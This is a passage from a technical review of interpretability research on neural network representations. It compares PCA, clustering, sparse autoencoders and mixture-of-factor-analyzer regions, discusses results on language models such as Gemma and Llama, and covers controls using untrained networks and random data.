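PCA extends this idea to many words. The best linear autoencoder projects the data onto their first m principal components. If the data vary in at most m dimensions, the readings are perfect, and the interference on each feature is proportional to that feature's own value when both are measured from their averages. For twelve features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each feature's own signal supplies one sixth of its reading, and the other eleven supply the rest.

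The projection also needs smaller weights. A network that recovers each of d features separately and filters out the interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so its squared weights add up to about d. For a projection onto m dimensions, they add up to exactly m. With 10,000 words and 200 hidden dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalises squared weights and therefore favours the projection. But this compares two ideal solutions, which may not be equally accurate. The projection works well only if the data are concentrated in a few dimensions, and a network that filters interference could reduce its squared weights by ignoring rare words.

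Prieto and colleagues first tested a ReLU autoencoder on twelve artificial features that occur together in a cycle, like neighbouring months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the autoencoder reproduced the circle that PCA finds. With six to ten, it instead arranged the features in six pairs pointing in opposite directions, which requires at least six dimensions. With twelve, every feature had its own perpendicular direction, and the weights showed no trace of the cycle. The data were the same throughout, so the arrangement of feature directions depends on the number of hidden dimensions as well as on how the features are related.

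Real text produced a mixture of the two solutions. In a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle, and a linear readout recovered the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The direction for "Christmas" lay near the one for December, and the presence of December helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". When all the months occurred, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

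Words connected with the Beatles depended on context even more. Given only the word "Beatles", the network barely reconstructed it. In real texts with related words around it, the R² was above 0.5, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the texts that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal for it.

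### Clusters of directions and clusters of patterns

The same networks produced clusters of related words. Prieto and colleagues plotted the word directions with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. With 200 hidden dimensions, the map showed distinct groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. Within a group of scientific words, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate areas. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when the researchers added weight decay at that size.

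The argument about weights predicts this, and it may help explain similar clusters of features in language models. The maps are better evidence for which words are neighbours than for how separate the groups are, because UMAP can exaggerate gaps and the researchers used a setting that packs neighbouring points tightly together.

Each point on these maps is the direction of one word, a column of W. In Elman's trees and most other cluster analyses of hidden layers, each point is an activation pattern or an average of several. In the bag-of-words network, the activation pattern for a text is the sum of its words' directions. The directions can form clusters when the activation patterns do not, and vice versa.

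In an invented example, "ball", "goal" and "team" all have directions close to (1, 0), and "song", "band" and "album" all have directions close to (0, 1), so the directions form two tight clusters. A text with two sports words and one music word has an activation pattern near (2, 1). If each word occurs in half of all texts, independently of the others, the patterns spread over a grid of sixteen positions, with 56 per cent at the four in the middle. They do not form separate sports and music clusters. The previous section's example with contexts was the opposite case, with clustered patterns but nearly perpendicular directions.

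The two kinds of cluster are likely to be related in a trained network, because words that occur in the same texts acquire similar directions, but finding one kind does not show that the other is present.

Averaging the patterns for each word, as Elman did, gives a third kind of picture. The average for "goal" is its own direction plus the directions of the words that accompany it, each weighted by how often it appears with "goal". Suppose "goal" and "team" never occur together, but each appears with the same ten other words, each present half the time. If all twelve words have perpendicular directions, the cosine between "goal" and "team" is 0, but the cosine between their averages is 0.71. The averages are similar only because the two words appear with the same other words. This is another form of the problem Plate warned Elman about, and its size can be calculated here because the features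 are known.

A word's place in a cluster is also weak evidence of whether the network can recover it. Prieto and colleagues looked only at words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, and found that these still formed meaningful clusters. The network had placed them near the words they tend to accompany without keeping enough information to identify which of them was present. A label such as "astronomy" may therefore be right for a cluster even when the hidden layer cannot distinguish most of the words in it.

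Orderly arrangements can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using pairs chosen so that no two cities were correlated. The cities' learned patterns contained a map of the country. A linear readout trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the part of each pattern that encoded the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing that part reduced it to 22 per cent. The map was a plot of the values of two graded features that the network had learned.

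### Hidden factors in separate subspaces

Graded features are also central to a line of work on transformers that predict sequences from a known hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. Because the current state is hidden, an ideal predictor keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities after every token. The list of probabilities is called a belief state. With three hidden states, the belief state is a point in a triangle, because the three probabilities add up to 1.

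Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer on sequences from a three-state model. The model's belief states, which are probability distributions over the three states, form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear projection of the transformer's final residual stream reproduced this fractal. The positions of the points encode the beliefs, so dividing the points into clusters would discard most of that information.

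In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) then studied sources made of several independent parts. There are two natural ways to represent beliefs about these parts. Suppose there are two hidden switches, each either up or down. A joint representation keeps a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers because the probabilities sum to one. A factored representation keeps one number for each switch, the probability that it is up. If the switches are independent, multiplying the probabilities for each switch gives the probability of any combination. But if the observer knows that the switches match without knowing which way they point, the factored representation gives each switch a probability of one half and loses the fact that they match.

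Shai and colleagues combined five hidden factors, each described by two numbers. A joint representation of all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one, which represents each factor separately, takes 10. At each step, every factor emitted a sub-token, and the researchers replaced each combination of five sub-tokens with a single arbitrary token. The transformer received only these 432 tokens, with no indication that they had parts.

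They used PCA to count how many dimensions the activations occupied. Before training, about 100 components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. During training this number fell steeply and settled at 11, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so the transformers learned the compact form even when the joint one would have fit.

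To test whether each factor had its own subspace, the researchers varied one of the five factors at a time and applied PCA to the resulting patterns. The dimensions found for each factor added up to 14, while all the patterns together occupied 12, so the subspaces overlapped very little. PCA worked well because the source had few factors and the network kept them nearly perpendicular. But PCA alone found only the total number of dimensions. To separate the factors, the researchers had to know them already so that they could construct inputs that varied only one.

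The separation was already present in the vectors that represent each token before any further processing. These vectors varied in about 12 dimensions. This matches a two-dimensional triangle for each of the three factors with three sub-tokens and a three-dimensional tetrahedron for each of the two factors with four. A cluster analysis of these vectors could at best find 432 groups, one for each token, although the tokens are all combinations of just 17 sub-tokens. The triangles also show that features can have overlapping directions even when a layer has many unused dimensions. Exactly one of a factor's three sub-tokens occurs at a time, so two dimensions are enough to tell them apart.

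In a final experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Uncertainty about which tokens are genuine makes the predictor's beliefs about the five factors depend on one another, so the factored representation now loses information. At every level of noise they tried, the networks' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded into more dimensions and the networks' predictions improved.

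The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factored representations. The results would also fit a network that learns the most useful distinctions first, if beliefs about single factors improve its predictions more than the links between the factors do. Training on a source in which the links matter more than the separate factors would help decide between the two explanations.

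## Clusters and sparse features in language models

The researchers who built the toy networks knew the features because they had chosen them. The features of a language model trained on ordinary text aren't known in advance, so an analyst has to assume a form for the activations, fit it to recordings, and then judge whether the resulting parts mean anything. Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption, taken from superposition, that each activation pattern is a sum of a few directions, any of which can occur with any other. A newer method draws on cluster analysis and treats each pattern as belonging to one region of activation space, with a small offset from the region's centre. Researchers have now fitted both forms to the same models.

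### Sums of directions

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its maximum observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

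A single pattern often contained several features that mattered. Given the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", two relevant features were active at the end, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The researchers set features to zero one at a time, and these two had the largest effect on the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" as the next word. A cluster label such as "sadness" would have left out the feature for wanting to be alone, which the model was also using.

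The SAE directions form clusters. Templeton and colleagues found directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and directions for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. They saw separate groups for weakened immunity, particular diseases and legal immunity around a direction for immunology. The themes around a direction for inner conflict blended into one another without clear groups. These are clusters of directions, like the word groups in the autoencoder trained on Wikipedia, not of activation patterns.

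The number of features depends partly on the size of the dictionary. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, much as a dendrogram gives more groups when the analyst cuts it lower. Even in the largest SAE, the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of London boroughs, although Claude could name them all. Rare concepts were the least likely to have a feature of their own. A combination of other features may still represent a concept that lacks its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

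### Features that need more than one direction

Some features cannot be represented along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no shift and rotation can split it into two parts that vary independently or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because they can vary separately. A feature whose values are seven points around a circle is irreducible, because a point's position along one axis limits its possible positions along the other.

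An SAE is likely to represent a circular feature with many similar directions in the plane of the circle. With only two directions, most points would need both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility.

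To test whether models use the circle of days, researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, so finding such an arrangement doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

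Engels and colleagues proposed a revised form of superposition, in which an activation pattern is a sum of many features, each in its own small subspace of one or more dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the others. This form allows clusters, because the weekday part of a pattern can take one of seven separate positions while other parts vary freely.

It was less clear whether points on the circle between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B and found that phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Clock times moved the activation pattern around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

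The weekday plane held only 0.2 per cent of the variation among hours, so the time of day was almost entirely outside it. Gupta and colleagues steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the direction for time of day made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they pushed. The same activation pattern therefore represents both a day, as one of a set of discrete positions, and a time, on a graded scale, and the two hardly interfere.

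For prompts that were ambiguous between two days, the space between those days was also mostly empty. The patterns stayed near one day and moved towards the centre of the circle. Averaging these patterns could still give a point halfway between the days, as with the two uses of "walks".

### How far to trust the directions

Curved features may explain some known problems with SAEs. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied graded concepts such as age, temperature and colour, whose activation patterns lie along curves or curved surfaces. An SAE can represent a curve with a small set of directions that are active together along its whole length, or it can tile the curve with different directions active on different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs in practice use an untidy mixture of the two, with many redundant directions.

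Many sets of directions can tile the same curve equally well, so two SAEs trained on the same activations may learn different sets. Steering with one direction may also fail because it pushes the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of directions that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, because similarity between directions is not always enough to find a curve.

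But SAEs can fail even when every feature is a single direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth 43 per cent. Most of the recovered features were the frequent ones, which fits the London boroughs result.

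The task was hard because the patterns had a width of exactly 100, while the compressed-sensing rule requires some multiple of 100 for 3,200 features with 20 active. The width did not make recovery impossible, however, since the fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally frequent. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with directions fixed near random values score almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests with real models. An SAE's list of active features is therefore a hypothesis about which features an activation pattern contains, even if the pattern can be rebuilt well from the list.

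### A region and an offset

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from clusters instead. They use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from 1996 that describes each activation pattern x as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre (or centroid) of region k, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions that belong to that region, z lists the pattern's coordinates along them, and ε is noise that is independent for each unit. The product Wₖz is the local offset. Fitting and using the model takes four steps:

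1. Run k-means on a sample of 4 million activation patterns and use the cluster centres as the starting values of μₖ.
2. Adjust the centres, directions, noise levels and region weights together, so that the recorded patterns become as probable as possible under the model.
3. For any pattern, calculate the posterior probability of each region, meaning how likely it is that the pattern came from that region.
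4. Estimate the coordinates z within the most probable region.

If πₖ is the weight of region k, the posterior probability is

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ),

where N is the density of a normal distribution. The covariance matrix Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ gives the region's shape, with Ψ holding the variance of the noise.

This rule and k-means can assign the same pattern to different regions. Suppose region A has its centre at (0, 0) and the direction (3, 0), while region B has its centre at (6, 3) and the direction (0, 3). The regions have equal weight, and the noise has a variance of 1 in each unit. The pattern (4, 0) is 3.6 from B's centre and 4 from A's, so k-means would put it in B. But A, unlike B, is stretched towards the pattern, so A has a posterior probability of 84 per cent. The estimated coordinate in A is 1.2, which gives an offset of (3.6, 0) from A's centre and leaves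 (0.4, 0) as noise.

Shafran and colleagues fitted the model to 100 million activation patterns from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten directions (rank 10). Each region also has a centre, so a mixture with 8,000 regions has 88,000 vectors. This is larger than the SAEs they compared it with for Gemma but smaller than those for Llama, which had about 65,000 and 131,000 directions respectively.

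### What the regions contain

Some regions were narrow and held a single word or a fixed pattern of text. One in Llama held the word "National", and its directions separated uses in sport from uses in the names of committees. Other regions were broad. One covered genres of fiction, with directions that promoted words such as "fantasy", "sitcom" and "detective".

In Gemma, adding regions made more of them narrow, so its patterns seemed to group mainly by word. In Llama, however, most regions stayed broad even with 32,000 of them, which suggests grouping by topic. Shafran and colleagues suspect that architecture partly explains the difference, but two models are too few to tell. The human annotators agreed perfectly on whether regions were narrow or broad in a sample of 29, but agreed much less on whether a direction was about meaning or form (an average kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and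 1 is perfect agreement).

Larger themes covered several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions in a neighbourhood of emotions. For each of 670 regions, Shafran and colleagues asked a language model whether the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61 per cent of cases, at least two in 36 per cent, and all three in 20 per cent. The paper gives no figures for randomly chosen regions, which would show how much of this agreement comes from nearness.

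### Which parts make sense

Shafran and colleagues also compared how well people can interpret the parts of each decomposition. For 50 activation patterns per method, they measured how much of each reconstruction came from interpretable parts, weighting each part by its length. The mixture scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. Without this weighting, an average of 75 per cent of the active SAE features were not directly interpretable from the context.

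The two methods were tested differently. An SAE feature passed if a language model judged its published, automatically written description relevant to the text. The model's judgements agreed substantially with those of graduate students, but a feature could still fail because its description was poor. The mixture had only two parts to judge, the centre and the whole offset. The offset passed if the pattern and its nearest neighbours in the region shared a clear concept that was absent or weaker among the most distant patterns. One such concept was enough, even if the ten coordinates also carried content that the annotators did not notice.

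Weighting by length further favours the mixture, because each centre includes whatever all activation patterns in the layer have in common, which an SAE usually represents with a separate constant. This shared part lengthens the centres and counts as interpretable whenever the centre does.

The 75 per cent figure is still a problem for reading an activation pattern as a list of SAE features, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern has only two meaningful parts.

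### Finding a particular variable

A harder test is whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, so that changing this part changes the model's answers as expected. Shafran and colleagues used tasks about the continent, language and country of an entity, and a task about the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. These are the scores, in per cent:

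| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, option position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
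| Llama, option position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

DAS is a supervised method that searches directly for the subspace carrying the variable. The mixture beat the SAEs on every task, but it had an advantage because the researchers fitted new mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training examples, whereas the SAEs were large and general-purpose.

Two further tests separate the contributions of the regions and the offsets. In one, the researchers allowed changes only to the centres in Gemma. The scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the score for option position fell from 80 to 39. The position of the correct option has little to do with a question's topic, so this is good evidence that an offset can carry information that the region does not.

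The other test used factor analysis with a single region, so it had no clusters. It matched the mixture on continent, language and country. These variables can therefore be accessed either by choosing between regions or through directions across the whole space, so the mixture's success does not show that the model uses regions.

On option position, the single region scored only about 35 per cent in both models, while PCA, which also doesn't divide the space into regions, scored 77.9 and 74.3. Shafran and colleagues take the single region's low score as support for local structure, but it may have had too few directions, since it had at most 50.

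### Two unrelated contents in one pattern

A region with an offset can represent much more than a plain cluster label, because it can combine one category with up to ten graded contents, such as "National" with a degree of relevance to sport. But it cannot put a pattern in two regions at once. The posterior probabilities add up to 1, so if a pattern were split evenly between a region for horror films and one for legal language, its starting point would be the average of the two centres, not their sum. The split represents uncertainty about which region the pattern came from.

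Suppose, then, that a text is a horror story written in legal language. The mixture has three ways to deal with this:

- It can use the region for horror and represent the legal style in the offset, if one of that region's ten directions happens to suit.
- It can have a separate region for legal horror stories.
- It can treat the legal style as noise and lose it.

A mixture that gives each combination of attributes its own region quickly uses up its regions. With 32,000 regions, it could cover every combination of about 180 topics with 180 styles, or of three attributes with about 30 values each. Offsets within regions have a different weakness, which Elman's cluster trees share. Each region has its own directions, so legal style in the horror region and legal style in the romance region are unrelated entries in the dictionary, and an analyst has to notice that they match. An SAE can use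 the same direction for both.

Shafran and colleagues did not vary two unrelated contents and check where each one went, so their data can't show how often each of these happens. There are signs of all three. In the multiple-choice task, a content appears in the offset. The growing share of narrow regions in Gemma suggests that some distinctions get their own regions when more are available.

The reconstruction errors suggest that the mixtures lose a good deal of information. With the same number of clusters, k-means had a squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the mixture's. The offsets therefore removed at most about a third of the variation that k-means leaves within its clusters, and the mixture treated the rest as noise. Some of it may really be noise, and SAEs also leave errors. Shafran and colleagues' figures show the mixtures with lower error than the SAEs in the earlier Llama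 layer, and in the later Gemma layer when they had 32,000 regions, although their text says the SAEs always had the lower error. Even so, the remainder could contain a good deal that neither the region nor the offset describes.

Gupta and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment. They took thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and recorded the activation pattern at that word. In the weekday plane, patterns for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven patterns with the same preceding text, and subtracted the average of the seven from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clear clusters appeared.

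The preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together, without changing their arrangement. The days form clusters, but each context adds its own shift, so the clusters overlap when patterns from many contexts are plotted together. This is direct evidence from a language model that one activation pattern can contain both a discrete state and added contents. An ordinary cluster analysis could miss the states because the clusters overlap. The subtraction worked because the researchers already knew which seven words to exchange, and an analyst looking for unknown clusters has no such list.

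### Steering towards a centre

Steering offers another way to test whether clusters matter to a model. Shafran and colleagues gave the models the prompt "I think that" and moved the last activation pattern part of the way towards a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ.

For SAEs, they instead added a multiple of one direction. They tried many strengths for each region or feature, and a language model scored the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. At the best strengths, the median score for mixtures was about twice that for SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. The mixtures' continuations were slightly less fluent on average. Stating the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

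These results show that a region's centre contains its theme in a form that later layers can use, but not that the model works with regions, because centres would have the same effect if it used only directions. Suppose "horror" has the direction (1, 0), "legal style" has the direction (0, 1), and half of all horror texts are in legal style. The centre of the horror texts is then (1, 0.5). Moving a purely legal pattern, (0, 1), halfway to that centre gives (0.5, 0.75). Adding half of the horror direction would also have raised the horror reading from 0 to 0.5, but moving towards the centre lowers the legal style reading by a quarter as well. The experiment could not detect this kind of loss, because a prompt like "I think that" has little other content to lose.

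When Shafran and colleagues added centres to the activation instead of moving it towards them, the average score in one Gemma layer fell from 0.24 to 0.12. They conclude that a centre represents an absolute position. Another explanation is that adding a centre also adds a second copy of everything common to all activations in the layer. Subtracting the overall average from each centre first would make the comparison fairer. Their examples also suggest that some offsets are not purely local, since adding a region's directions to activations outside it often still promoted the expected words.

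A better test of whether clusters are separate states is to move an activation between two centres and see how the output changes. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday and saw the output probabilities change smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that the result depends on the layer. When they moved the activation around the weekday circle in layer 28 of Llama, close to the output, the predictions changed fairly smoothly. In layer 2, the predictions hardly changed near each day and then jumped between days, as they would if each day had its own stable region. Part of the jump occurs because the names of the days are separate words that the model can predict. With those words excluded from the output, the jumps were smaller but still present.

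## Controls with untrained networks and artificial data

Most of the pictures in the earlier sections come from trained networks, but training does not necessarily explain everything they show. The inputs have structure of their own, and the architecture and the analysis can each add more. To separate these influences, researchers apply the same methods to untrained networks and to artificial data without structure.

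### Clusters before training

Kolen argued that clusters form in random recurrent networks because each input symbol moves all possible states into a smaller part of activation space. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková made this argument precise and measured how useful the clusters are.

A simple case from Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, shows the mechanism. Each new symbol pulls the network's state part of the way towards a fixed code for that symbol:

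r(t) = ρ r(t − 1) + (1 − ρ) x(t),

where r is the state, x(t) is the code of the current symbol, and ρ is the share of the old state that remains. If ρ is ¼ and the codes are 0 for "a" and 1 for "b", this is the one-unit network with the tone from the section on stable states. Starting from 0.5, the sequence "abbab" takes the state through 0.125, 0.781, 0.945 and 0.236 to 0.809. The sequence "aabab" ends at 0.797. The two histories differ in their second symbol, but each later step leaves only a quarter of the difference, so after three shared symbols the states are almost the same.

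Histories ending in "ab" lead to states below 0.82, and those ending in "bb" lead to states above 0.93. Each group divides again by the symbol before those two. A dendrogram would show a tree of recent inputs, even though the network has learned nothing. The nested groups form a fractal, and *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2003) reports that the activations of larger untrained networks also form fractal clusters.

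The same happens whenever every symbol multiplies the distance between any two states by at most ρ, where ρ is below 1. Two histories that share their last n symbols then lead to states no further apart than ρⁿ times the width of the state space. Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved that small weights and a squashing activation function guarantee this shrinking. Training usually starts from small random weights, so the condition often holds before training.

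To find out what such clusters are worth, Tiňo and colleagues ran k-means on a network's hidden patterns, counted which symbol followed each cluster in a training sequence, and used the counts to predict a new sequence. One sequence recorded changes in the brightness of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols. The other consisted of nested strings such as 1243, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, in reverse order. The table gives the average surprise at the next symbol, which is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for a blind guess among the four symbols:

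| Predictor | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Trained network's own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |

A Markov model predicts from the last few symbols, and this one uses a longer history only where that helps. On the laser data, the untrained network's clusters predicted slightly better than the Markov model, and training added little. An analyst who looked only at the trained network could easily have credited training for its clusters, though the untrained network's were nearly as good.

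Training mattered much more for the nested strings, which no fixed-length memory can handle. It closed more than four fifths of the gap between the untrained clusters' score and the best possible score, which was about 0.48. The untrained network's random weights determined where its clusters lay, but the counts came from the training sequence, so its score still depended partly on data.

Contraction cannot explain every cluster in a trained network. A contracting network loses information about old inputs and can have only one attractor for a constant input. Sussillo and Barak's memory network stored the sign of an input pulse long after the pulse ended, and it had eight attractors for a constant input.

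### Groups and curves from unstructured data

K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, and the usual measure of fit, the share of variance explained, can make them look convincing. If points are spread evenly along a line, k groups leave 1/k² of the variance unexplained, so two groups explain 75 per cent, three explain 89 per cent and ten explain 99 per cent. For a normal distribution, two groups explain 64 per cent, even though it has only one peak.

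These figures fall steeply as dimensions are added. For normally distributed points in 100 independent dimensions with equal variance, splitting the points into two groups accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the variance. Analysts who keep one or two principal components before clustering can therefore get a much better fit without having found any gaps. It is more useful to compare the activations with artificial points that have the same mean and covariance but no clusters.

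PCA can turn a path with no overall plan into a smooth curve. Take the four points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), where each step goes in a new direction. Their first two components account for 68 and 20 per cent of the variance and give these positions:

| Point | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
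| (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The plot is U-shaped, although the original path never turns back. A reader might wrongly take the U to show a process that leaves its starting condition, goes through a middle phase and then partly returns.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that long random walks give the same kind of picture. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, random steps are nearly perpendicular. If each has length 1, the dot product of the positions at times s and t is close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. Every such walk therefore has almost the same table of dot products, and that table determines the PCA plot. For a walk of n steps, component k accounts for a share of the variance equal to

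6 / (π²k²),

which is 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. The position along component k follows cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first always gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

The proof comes from a study of plots of a network's weights during training, but it applies to other sequences of points. In a transformer, each layer adds something to the residual stream, so a plot of one token's path through the layers could show the same curve if the additions are similar in size and nearly perpendicular to each other.

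The risk is smaller for Elman's sentence paths because his network's activity stayed within fixed limits and he calculated the components from many sentences that passed through similar states. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also found that the dominant components weaken if something pulls the walk strongly back towards its starting point, which makes the positions almost independent samples.

Smooth responses can produce regular curves in the principal components even when nothing in the data moves. For example, eight units can be arranged in a ring so that each of eight inputs fully activates a different unit and half-activates its two neighbours. The first two components place the inputs on a circle and account for 73 per cent of the variance. The next two account for another 25 per cent and place opposite inputs at the same point. An analyst might mistake them for a second variable, although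 the inputs differ only in their position on the ring. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on work by Shinn, warn that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical properties, which may not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

### Sparse features from random weights

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need the same kind of check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. For some versions, they replaced the weights in every matrix with random values that had the same mean and variance. Another version was the model before training. In a separate control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random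 vector every time it occurred, so that no token had a consistent input.

To score an SAE feature, a language model read the texts that most activated the feature, wrote a description, and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts also activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control with changing token vectors scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in small models.

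Some researchers replied that the scoring favours the features that are easiest to describe. Many SAE features respond to a single token, and the description "activates on this word" is easy to write and check. A random transformer can produce such features because each token has its own fixed input vector, and these vectors remain distinguishable after passing through random weights.

Heap and colleagues' own results support this reply. Features from the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they were becoming more abstract. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones, and they do not claim that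 SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

Random weights can also preserve superposition that is already in the input. If an activation pattern is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, then multiplying it by any matrix M gives

f₁Mw₁ + f₂Mw₂ + …,

which has the same features with the same values in new directions. Transformers also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser as well, but they did not establish which effect explains the transformer results.

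Clusters in language models could have the same origin. Random weights would also be expected to produce Shafran and colleagues' narrow regions, which each hold a single word. Their broader topic regions also need to be compared with those of an untrained network, because random attention mixes in vectors from earlier tokens, and texts on one topic share many words.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but randomized parts of the SAE. In the version that came closest to an ordinary SAE, the directions started out random, and each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value during training. This version explained 79 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for an ordinary SAE of the same type. When the same constraint was applied to another type of SAE, the features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 without it.

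Under that restriction, the directions could still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that value, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Completely fixed random directions are a stricter control, and they explained just 58 per cent of the variance.

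Fixed directions did as well as the ordinary SAE on a test that picks the single best SAE feature for a concept and uses it to classify texts. Both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

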